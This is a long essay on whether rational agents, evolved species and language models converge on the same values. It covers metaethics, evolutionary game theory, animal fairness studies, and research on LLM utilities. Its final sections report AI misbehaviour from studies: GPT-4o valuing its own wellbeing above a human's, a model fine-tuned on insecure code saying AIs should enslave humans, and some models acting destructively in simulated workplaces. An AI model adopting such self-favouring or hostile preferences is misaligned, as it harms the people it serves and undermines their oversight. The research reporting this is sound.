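David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises a more general objection to arguments of this type. Suppose that anything that counts as an agent must have certain aims. One could still ask why one should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks those aims. The usual reply is that nobody can avoid being an agent, since even asking for a reason is something agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to stop playing a game does not give anyone a reason to care about winning it.

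Smith's parasite example shows the difficulty. A tapeworm that could reflect might understand exactly what makes a parasite a good one and still wonder whether it had any reason to be one. In the same way, the paperclip program could accept that it is a poor agent by Smith's standard and keep making paperclips. Smith could say that this leaves the program open to criticism, but the criticism would not give it any new desire.

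### Strange preferences without mistakes

The philosopher Sharon Street tests claims about what reason requires using imaginary agents she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, who have bizarre final preferences but make no error of fact or logic. One is Derek Parfit's man who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Another is Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants only that other people suffer as much as possible.

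In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street argues that such agents seem irrational mainly because we have not fully imagined them. Once we do, she thinks, we find no mistake in their reasoning and should accept that they have reason to do what they consistently want. She also warns against picturing an ordinary human, because a real tyrant would almost certainly have other values that his cruelty frustrates.

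In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell (2009) reports that Street distinguishes two versions of Parfit's case of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man's preferences might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets scheduling an operation for that day. He would then be at war with himself, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. Or he might be indifferent to Tuesday's pain at all times, including on Tuesday. Street's example is Indy, who feels the pain but remains calm, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the heat of burning coals. Perhaps Indy hardly suffers, in which case his choice is not so strange.

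Chappell objects that Indy is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preference depends on this change in himself and has little to do with the day. Parfit needs a man who would feel the same agony on any day and ignores it only because it will fall on a Tuesday.

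To separate the two, Chappell gives Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. He can suffer intensely on Tuesday, while the machine makes him believe it is Wednesday, or suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and his apparent indifference came only from his unusual ability to ignore pain. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

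This is a good criticism of Street's example because it shows that imagining the man in detail had changed what he was choosing. But Chappell relies on the intuition that choosing the intense suffering is irrational, and does not find a contradiction in the man who chooses it. Street can admit that the choice seems irrational and still ask what the man has overlooked. We also mind pain on every day of the week, so our intuitions are weak evidence that every possible rational agent would agree with us.

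On Smith's early theory, the man's exception for Tuesdays could count as a fault because it makes his desires less general and less unified. Smith would then have to answer Hubin's question about why that matters. But requiring generality doesn't rule out Caligula's desire that all other people suffer, which is about as general as the desire that they all flourish. On Smith's later theory, Caligula is a bad agent because he interferes with everyone he can. Caligula could accept this and still ask Enoch's question about why he should be a good agent.

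### Who "we" are

If coherent eccentrics are possible, there may be nothing that every rational agent would want. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis offered an account of value that does not depend on all rational agents wanting something in common. Roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

According to Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. An addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. Lewis's ideal conditions for valuing are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with a thing, which means imagining as vividly and thoroughly as we can what it would be like for it to be real. He does not require us to unify our desires or to justify them to every other rational being.

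On Lewis's theory, what counts as a value depends on who "we" are, and he takes "we" to mean, roughly, the speaker and those with similar dispositions to value things. He describes the theory as conditionally relativist. If all human beings would value the same things after imagining them fully, those things are values for all of us. If not, two people who disagree about whether something is valuable may be speaking for different groups, and each may be right. Gibbard's Caligula might be the only member of his group, and a Martian with different dispositions need not be mistaken about value.

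Lewis admitted that this falls short of what many people expect, which is that values would be the same whatever anyone was disposed to want. He thought that, strictly speaking, nothing meets that expectation, but that what he describes comes close enough to be called value. The theory also avoids Sobel's objection about pain. A person who discovers that distant minds do not care about pain still has her reason to avoid it, because those minds may not be among "us".

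However, agreement is trivial if "we" includes only those who would agree after reflection. To learn anything about convergence, one has to choose the group in advance, for example all living humans, and then find out how similar their dispositions are. Whether human values converge is then a question about psychology, which one can answer without asking what every possible mind would want.

### Combining advisers who still differ

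A group chosen in advance may well go on disagreeing. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asks what the moral facts would be in that case, on theories that take moral facts to consist in what a community of idealised advisers would prefer. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it, where such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, has unlimited imagination, and is disinterested and consistent. Richard Brandt proposed that an act is wrong if it is prohibited by every moral code that all fully rational people would support. But he allowed that they might not all support the same code, and suggested that "wrong" could then refer to the code the speaker would support if fully rational.

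Adler's advisers are rational, well informed and impartial. Smith had argued that such advisers must also agree, because a justification for a desire has to be one that other people could recognise. On his view, if you have the same information as I do and reason just as well, but want something else, I cannot see my desire as justifiable to you. Adler replies that this argument works only if a justification is not allowed to refer to the person who gives it. He imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes because equality fits the deepest values that she and her parents have always held. She is impartial and consistent, but someone with a different upbringing could be just as impartial and consistent and still disagree with her.

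Suppose, then, that three such advisers rank three harms that a policy might cause:

| Adviser | Least bad | In between | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Injury | Loss of liberty | Pain |
| Second | Loss of liberty | Pain | Injury |
| Third | Pain | Injury | Loss of liberty |

If the majority decides, injury is less bad than loss of liberty by two votes to one. By the same margin, loss of liberty is less bad than pain, and pain is less bad than injury. These judgments form a cycle, so they give no consistent moral ranking. Majority voting does produce a consistent ranking when the advisers' preferences fit certain patterns. For instance, an odd number of advisers can rank tax rates by majority vote if each has a favourite rate and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction.

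Adler proves that if the advisers could have any consistent rankings, and there are more than two options, only the Unanimity Rule meets some plausible conditions. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every adviser thinks so. The conditions are that if all the advisers prefer one option to another, it must be morally better; if they all think it at least as good, it must be at least as good; each adviser must count equally; and the comparison between two options must depend only on how the advisers rank those two. The Unanimity Rule implies that none of the three harms is better than, worse than or equal to any of the others.

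Smith made his advisers agree by setting a demanding standard of rationality. Adler instead allows advisers to differ in any consistent way, and it follows that two options are morally comparable only if no adviser dissents. In a large group, this would leave many questions unanswered. If each of a thousand advisers independently had a 99.9% chance of preferring one option, they would all prefer it only about 37% of the time.

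One could avoid this by dropping the condition that only the two options being compared matter. The Borda rule gives each option points according to its place in every adviser's ranking, such as two for least bad, one for the middle and none for worst. Each harm in the table would get three points, so the rule would count them all as equally bad. But whether a policy that promotes happiness is better than one that promotes liberty could then depend on whether the government was also considering a policy on health. Adler finds this odd, though he admits that one might accept it to avoid so many unanswerable comparisons.

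Under the Unanimity Rule, a single Caligula on the panel of advisers could prevent anything from being better than torture. Adler doubts that any idealised adviser would prefer more torture, unless such advisers were radically different from the moral thinkers we know. His panel also includes only people who actually exist, so a merely imaginary Caligula would not count, whereas Smith required every possible rational being to agree. But on the broadest version of the theory, every existing person counts, human or not, so the panel could include someone from another planet. Adding an adviser can remove a judgement that one option is at least as good as another, but can never create one. If Martians existed and ranked things very differently from us, many options that are now better than others would therefore no longer be better, unless the panel were limited to humans.

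## Whether evolution leads to the same values

How differently Martians would rank things depends partly on how they came to exist. If natural selection produced them, as it produced us, their wants might resemble ours or suit only Martian life. Charles Darwin thought in *The Descent of Man* that other social animals could develop a conscience, but that it might command quite different things from ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote in the second edition (1874), unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

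Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Such an animal enjoys the company of its fellows and feels some sympathy for them. If it neglects a companion to satisfy its hunger, the hunger passes and is soon hard to recall, but the social instinct remains, so the animal feels dissatisfied when it remembers what it did. Once the group has language, its members can say how they think each should act, and habit strengthens their obedience. This explains why the animal would have a conscience, but not which acts it would think were right. Worker bees kill their brothers, so an intelligent one that spared hers might feel the regret that a person feels after abandoning a friend.

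The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that "a superior bee" would want a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had used infanticide, among other methods. This is a weak answer, because Sidgwick's bee has presumably reflected on the matter, and many people who reflect on infanticide reject it. The writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that Darwin's bee example reversed the principles of social duty, and Darwin replied that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. On that reading, bees and humans agree only thinly, in Sobel's sense. Both approve of what is good for the community, but they disagree about whether that includes killing one's brothers.

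### Ruse and Wilson on other intelligent species

The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson argue in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986) that ethical premises probably differ from one intelligent species to another. They hold that human thinking follows "epigenetic rules", inherited developmental tendencies that make people more likely to adopt some beliefs and behaviours than others. For example, when speakers of 20 languages placed their colour words on a chart, the words clustered around blue, green, yellow and red. The Dani of New Guinea, who had very few colour words, learned invented colour words about twice as fast when the words matched these clusters.

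Ruse and Wilson's main moral example is incest. Children who live closely together before about age six rarely form strong sexual bonds later, even if they are unrelated and their families want them to marry. Ruse and Wilson think that this inhibition evolved because inbreeding harms offspring, and that taboos reinforce it. On their account, such rules come from a species' genetic history, so a species with a different history would have different rules. Its members might think cannibalism or killing parents highly moral. Human cultures tend to converge, they argue, because nearly all people have similar rules.

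The incest example also supports the opposite conclusion. Inbreeding is dangerous for any sexually reproducing species that carries hidden genetic defects, and as one would expect, many distantly related species avoid it. But some mites and fig wasps routinely mate with their siblings. Selection can apparently produce the same aversion in species that face the same problem, and no aversion in species that live differently.

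The same is true of kin selection, the process by which genes for helping relatives spread because the relatives carry copies. Roughly, such a gene spreads if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper.

Human siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so evolution favours helping a sibling who gains more than twice what the helper loses. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker has a relatedness of 3/4 to a sister with the same father but only 1/4 to a brother. For evolution to favour her help, the sister must gain more than 4/3 of the worker's loss, and the brother more than four times that loss. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so most sisters are related by less than 3/4. Even so, the same evolutionary mechanism could lead a bee to favour sisters over brothers and a human to care equally about both.

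Ruse (1986), in *Evolutionary Ethics*, gives the example of termites, which lose the parasites they need for digestion when they moult and eat each other's faeces to replace them. If our ancestors had lived like that, we might regard eating faeces as a duty. However, Ruse admits that a follower of Kant could explain this duty by a prohibition on suicide, which human beings could share with these termite-like people. The two would then differ only in what they had to eat to stay alive, which is a difference in instrumental preferences.

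Ruse (1984) suggests in *Evolution and Morality* that descendants of cave-dwellers might have felt morally obliged to eat their children, but he does not describe how these creatures live. Kracher (2006) argues in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia* that invented aliens help in moral argument only if they could exist in our universe and we know enough about them to understand their choices. He cites the philosopher Mary Midgley's complaint that philosophers often claim they can imagine a tribe without taking the trouble to do it. Some fish eat part of their brood, so child-eating parents are possible, but we would want to know which children Ruse's creatures eat and what they gain by it.

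In 1985 Ruse published an essay called *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* His other papers of the time argue that morality depends on a species' evolved nature. If so, we can't answer the question without knowing how Andromedans evolved. They might release eggs and sperm into the sea, as many fish do, and have no word for rape. We could still ask whether they object to forcing one another to do things, which would be a better test of whether they share our values.

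### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A moral realist could accept that species evolve different values and say that some species are mistaken. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) asks why ours would not be one of them. Her premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, most people think they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and ancestors who thought so probably left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males might feel that they ought to kill cubs fathered by others, and females might not hold it against them.

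Realists, as Street uses the word, believe in evaluative facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. They have to say how those facts relate to the forces that shaped our values, and she argues that they have no good answer.

If realists say that selection has no relation to evaluative truth, they must treat it as an irrelevant influence on our values. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course, in which case you would get there only by luck. Different selection pressures would have shaped the values of intelligent lions, and if those values happened to match ours, the match would not be evidence that either species had found the truth.

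Realists can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the evaluative facts. This would support convergence, since the same ability might be useful to other intelligent species. But Street thinks the explanation is scientifically poor. Parents who feel that they should feed their babies tend to feed them, and so raise more of them, whether or not there is an independent fact that they should.

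Ruse had made a similar argument. He imagined two universes that are identical except that only one contains an objective morality. The same people would evolve in both and believe the same things about right and wrong, so the objective morality would be redundant. He had earlier compared the moral sense to eyesight, which also evolved and yet reveals real objects. Ruse (2017) recalls that the philosopher J. L. Mackie's review of his 1979 book on sociobiology set him thinking in new ways. The comparison with eyesight seems to fail, because we have to mention the lion to explain why it helped our ancestors to see one, but we can explain why it helped them to love their children without mentioning any moral fact.

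Street doubts that reflection can correct whatever natural selection got wrong, because people can only test some of their values against others, and selection has influenced those too. If Street is right, a human and an intelligent lion could each reflect carefully and still have very different values.

Street's dilemma is an argument against independent evaluative facts. It does not show that different species would evolve different values, because they could come to agree without any such facts if selection favored the same values in all of them. Whether it did depends on how similar their circumstances were.

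### Dividing a cake without knowing what fairness is

Any species that lives in groups has to share food, deal with cheats and decide whom to trust. Selection might produce the same solutions repeatedly, as it produced wings in both birds and bats. Even Ruse and Wilson think that the fairness stressed by social-contract philosophers looks like a product of reciprocal altruism, in which unrelated individuals gain by exchanging help. That process need not be limited to primates. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a related argument based on norms that help civilisations grow. The approval of cooperation across human societies is weak evidence for such claims, because all those societies belong to one species.

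The American philosopher Brian Skyrms tested part of this idea in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), using simulated players who divide a cake. Each of two players demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. With three possible demands, a player receives the following:

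| Player's demand | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Players do not reason about their demands. Each follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation.

If everyone demands half, no other strategy can spread, because anyone who demands more gets nothing and anyone who demands less gets less. But a population in which half the players demand a third and half demand two thirds is also stable. Players who demand a third always get it. Players who demand two thirds get it only when they meet someone who demands a third, which happens half the time, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against players who demand a third, averages a quarter, and dies out.

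Skyrms also cut the cake into ten slices and started the process from thousands of random mixtures of strategies. About 62% of the runs ended with everybody demanding half. Most of the rest ended with some players demanding four slices and others six.

Equal division does better if players meet their own type more often than chance would predict, as they might if relatives live near each other. Suppose a fraction *e* of each player's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. In the game with three demands, a newcomer who demands half in the unequal population now averages

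½ × (*e* + ½),

while everyone else still averages 1/3. The newcomer therefore does better once *e* is more than 1/6. Skyrms found that with a correlation of 0.2, the unequal population was no longer stable and equal division took over.

Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny dispute this use of correlation in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (1998). Greedy players do best against modest ones and get nothing when they meet each other, so they would gain by seeking out modest partners and avoiding other greedy players. Such pairings would help the unequal population survive. We would need to know how a species' members choose partners to say which effect is stronger.

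The players in Skyrms's model are also interchangeable, which real animals often are not. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001), Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young simulated bargaining among agents with meaningless but visible tags. Some of their populations settled into a custom in which agents with one tag regularly got more than agents with the other. In a species with queens and workers, such a custom could be based on much larger differences than a tag. The 62% figure is the share of one set of simulated starting points from which equal division evolved, not the probability that aliens will divide things equally.

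D'Arms raised a further problem in *When Evolutionary Game Theory Explains Morality, What Does It Explain?* (2000). A model of why creatures split a cake evenly explains a pattern of behaviour. But on one plausible view of morality, thinking that an act is wrong means roughly thinking that it deserves a sanction such as blame or guilt. An evolutionary explanation of morality would then have to explain why creatures make such judgements. The cake model does not explain this, because a player who always demands half is not judging anyone.

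### Whether a radically different morality is possible

In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, the historian of science Robert Richards rejects the possibility of aliens like Ruse and Wilson's. He agrees that our moral capacity evolved much as Darwin proposed, but claims that a radically different moral system is impossible. In his view, our moral judgements are objective and bind everyone, and we cannot even coherently conceive of an alien morality fundamentally different from ours.

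In an earlier paper, *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), Richards argued that humans evolved to act for the good of the community. One could defend his claim about aliens by defining morality to include concern for the community. Darwin's bees would then share our morality, and would kill their brothers because life in a hive is different. A species that cared nothing for the community would have no morality, so it could not have a different one.

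This would make the claim true, but we could infer little from it about what aliens want. Ruse imagines creatures who hate one another and think they ought to. They cooperate warily because each knows that the others hate him, and they might adopt rules about liberty much like ours. Richards could deny that their duty to hate is a moral duty, but they would still want one another to suffer.

Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser offer a more limited defence of moral truth in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017). They propose that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the conditions and practices that support or undermine it. People who hold true beliefs about these things tend to do better in their dealings with others. This answers the charge that moral facts are redundant, because we can't explain why the beliefs were useful without mentioning what makes cooperation work. Sterelny and Fraser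 think this only partly vindicates moral thinking, since selection for true beliefs is just one of several origins of our moral psychology.

If they are right, intelligent species would have some reason to discover the same general truths, such as that cooperation tends to break down when cheats go unpunished. But many facts about cooperation would vary with the species. Killing males that consume the winter stores may help to keep a hive together, but it would wreck a human village. Human beings and intelligent bees could learn both facts and agree about them completely, just as people can agree about how red wine affects different people. This agreement in belief would not give either species the other's wants, and Ruse's haters would find accurate beliefs as useful as anyone else would.

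### Monkeys, grapes and cucumber

Experiments on other animals could show whether a concern for fairness has evolved outside our species. In the best-known, *Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal trained five female capuchin monkeys to exchange a token for a piece of cucumber while a partner monkey watched. When both monkeys received cucumber, the exchange failed about 5% of the time. It failed roughly 40% of the time when the partner received a grape, which capuchins prefer, for the same token, and about 80% of the time when the partner received a grape for nothing.

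The capuchins may have refused cucumber simply because they saw a grape and hoped for one, though many people took the refusals as evidence that monkeys object to unfair treatment. In a control condition, the capuchins also refused cucumber more often when the experimenters placed a grape where a partner would have been. Joseph Henrich pointed out that a monkey who refuses cucumber increases the inequality, since her partner keeps the grape, whereas a refusal in the ultimatum game leaves the players equal.

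Capuchins would be limited evidence of convergence in any case, because they are primates and might have inherited an aversion to unequal treatment from an ancestor they share with us. More distant relatives would be better evidence. In a study by Friederike Range and colleagues (2009), dogs stopped offering a paw sooner when another dog got food for it and they did not. They did not seem to mind when the other dog's food was better than theirs.

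Later research casts doubt on all of this evidence. *No Evidence for Inequity Aversion in Non-Human Animals* (Oded Ritov and colleagues, 2024) analysed 60,430 observations from 23 experiments on 18 species, in which animals could accept or refuse a reward. Overall, the animals did not refuse because a partner was getting more. This is much stronger evidence than the behaviour of five monkeys. Animals may still object to inequality in ways that such experiments miss. Also, none of these species has anything like human language or intellect, which Darwin thought a conscience required. But several of them live in complex groups and cooperate, so group life alone does not seem to produce a dislike of getting less than others.

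### The same rules for different reasons

Even if selection led every intelligent species to similar rules of conduct, their final preferences could differ. Ruse describes several ways a species might come to cooperate. Ants do so through innate responses to chemicals. A species with much larger brains might calculate whether each act of help would benefit the helper. Humans feel that they ought to help, which Ruse thinks is more flexible than instinct and quicker than calculation. If a member of each species feeds a hungry companion, the human may want the companion to be well for its own sake, the calculating creature wants a favour in return, and the ant may not want anything.

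We cannot tell such motives apart in Skyrms's model, because it contains only demands and payoffs. A player might demand half because she values equality, because she expects to get nothing if she demands more, or because she has always done it. To find out which, we would have to see what she did when circumstances changed. If Ruse's haters could harm their neighbours without fear of retaliation, they would no longer have a reason to respect their neighbours' liberty, but someone who valued that liberty for its own sake still would.

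Species with the same final preferences could also follow different rules. Suppose two species care above all that as many of their young as possible survive. Parents with plenty of food might think it monstrous to abandon a weak infant, while parents with so little that feeding every infant would starve them all might think it monstrous not to. An anthropologist who recorded only their rules would find a deep moral disagreement, but each species might adopt the other's rule if it lived in the other's conditions.

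Evolved values may also favour one's own group. Darwin observed that social animals direct their sympathy towards members of their own community, not their whole species. Martians might have evolved the same disposition. Each species would then want its own communities to flourish, and the two could still go to war over a planet they both needed.

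## What the preferences of language models show

Nobody can test predictions about Martian values, but people can now put thousands of questions to large language models, which did not evolve by natural selection. These programs learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Their developers then train them further to act as helpful assistants. Having preferences does not require feelings, so researchers can compare how different models rank outcomes.

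### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For each question, they described two outcomes and told the model to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would be counted as indifferent.

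They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted the answers according to the formula

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each variance is ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

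Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers were consistent, because one can fit numbers to any answers, even random ones. No utility function can represent circular preferences. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models.

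More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. They measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. This measure can be high even when models disagree about some choices. Suppose one model assigns −10 to a nuclear war, 9 to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, 1 to saving 100 cats and 0 to saving 100 dogs, and another swaps the figures for cats and dogs. Their similarity is 0.99, although they would disagree whenever they had to choose between the animals. Nearly everyone prefers a cure for Alzheimer's to a nuclear war, so a list with many such outcomes will make most minds look alike.

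Some of the outcomes also concern the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If every model had the same preference about itself, the measure would count this as agreement, even though each model would be favoring itself, much as Francis and Charles each wanted Milan for himself.

### How much the answers depend on the question

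The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, one life in the country with the higher b is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other. A rate of 10 requires d/a to be about 2.3, and halving d would reduce the rate to about 3.2. Modest changes in a model's answers can therefore greatly change the rate.

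Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to use a scale to compare the value of lives in the same countries. When the scale had no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not repeat the original experiment exactly. The model may be indifferent, in which case forced choices show only how it breaks ties, or it may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny favouring some countries if asked directly.

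Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between countries. It would make little sense to ask which culture's values such a model shares.

Later work on newer models partly supports both sides. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the forced-choice method with 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked some questions plainly and embedded others in a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the typical pair of outcomes,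 the largest exchange rate across contexts was about 2.5 times the smallest. In a related test of one model's preferences among countries, changing the task had a much larger effect than rewording the question.

The shifts were greatest on some of the questions that matter most for convergence. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them in the plain version. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the context changed what the model preferred or only its estimate of what the user wanted it to write. A speechwriter who works for two politicians will also defend different priorities in each one's speeches. We can be fairly confident that these models rank saving a life above receiving money, but we can't say how many lives of one kind they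 would give up for lives of another.

### Choices that models must carry out

Answers to hypothetical questions may have little to do with behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that fitted utilities were orderly, in that saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. But according to a later summary in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), offering models outcomes they preferred did not reliably make them work harder. If a person responded this way, we would take it as a sign that they did not much want the reward.

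Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they had chosen. The models agreed fairly closely about which types of question to answer, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings. They liked explaining concepts and disliked making ethical judgements. Their rankings of professional work agreed less, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs hardly agreed. More capable models had fewer circular preferences about questions. The same trend for work tasks was not statistically significant once the researchers removed models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed.

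The models also agreed more in what they wrote than in what they did. They wrote 400 essays with complete freedom, and another model classed 84% of them as contemplative. When they had free time with a web browser and other tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found that all the models it tested avoided risk, but some much more than others. This resembles the evidence on humans, who often rank things similarly but care about them to different degrees.

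Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, report much closer agreement. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each answer expressed a different value, such as security, achievement or benevolence. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

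The contrast is less striking than it looks. Most of the models answered about 75,000 questions each, while each person answered about 107. Someone who chooses a value 10% of the time in the long run will typically be about three percentage points off that rate in 107 answers, so some of the variation among people is noise. Two models can also choose benevolence equally often but in different situations. Language models wrote all the answer options, so the models may have agreed about which advice was sensible, whatever value it was meant to express.

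Even so, the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the human participants. The models were therefore about as close to the average person as they were to one another, as one would expect if they had all learned from what people write. The values they expressed on a questionnaire predicted their choices only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.3, compared with 0.4 for people. More seriously, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of models that act on their own, reports that some models with high scores on tests of moral judgement act destructively in simulated workplaces when their goals conflict.

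### Similar pictures of the world

Models could come to represent the world in similar ways without having similar preferences. A model turns each picture or sentence it receives into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

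To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, they list the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, do the same for its caption with the language model, and count how many appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as models became more capable.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measuring how much similarity remained. In a set of 1,001 pictures, for example, two lists of a picture's ten nearest neighbours would overlap by 1% on average by chance alone. After the correction, the trend towards similarity in the representations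 as a whole largely disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close together in different models.

Researchers still dispute how far the convergence goes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models also share large-scale structure, based on the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the links that two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the earlier one. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction may have removed the large-scale trend, and they consider the question open.

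Even if models' representations converged completely, their preferences could still differ. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict a large model's utilities quite well by multiplying the numbers in its representation of an outcome by fixed weights and adding up the results. Reversing the sign of every weight would reverse the ranking without changing the representations, so two systems could agree about which outcomes are similar but have opposite preferences. Shared representations may make it easier for minds to share preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues only hypothesize that representations and preferences converge for the same reason.

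### Changing a model's values without teaching it much

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples, tests more directly whether knowledge determines values. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to situations outside the training examples.

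Jan Betley and colleagues reported a larger change in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics. When the researchers asked the model a selection of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, and in some it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The change also did not appear in a model trained on examples where the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

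Examples of bad code contain no evidence that enslaving people is good, and training on them probably didn't erase what the model had learned about morality from a large part of the world's writing. If that knowledge had determined the model's values, the training should not have changed them. The result supports the orthogonality thesis, at least for systems of this kind. But most of the model's answers were still harmless, and the training may have changed which character the model tended to play rather than given it new final preferences.

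Training on one kind of bad behaviour brought out many others, which also suggests that the model had connected them. This is some evidence for Davidad's claim that models learn a general concept of good. It is also evidence that a system can have that concept and act against it.

### Agreement among minds with the same teachers

Agreement among language models is weak evidence that different kinds of mind converge on the same values, because the models are not independent. Fairness in capuchins would likewise be weak evidence that fairness evolves everywhere, because capuchins share ancestors with us. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of human text, then use similar methods to train them towards similar behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that overlapping training data explains utility convergence. A larger model may simply reproduce the patterns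 in that text more accurately.

The values that models agree on support this suspicion. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to models, concludes that they reproduce the dominant norms of their training text and have a consistent Western bias. If models agreed because any reasoning mind would accept these values, their resemblance to the values of the people who wrote most of the text would be a remarkable coincidence.

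Developers did not intend all of the agreement. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid tedious work and tasks in real estate, and it is hard to see why any company would deliberately train them to do so. The aversion to tedious work may come from human complaints about it in the training data. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models before assistant training, so they could not tell when the preferences appeared.

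### Davidad's case for improvement through reflection

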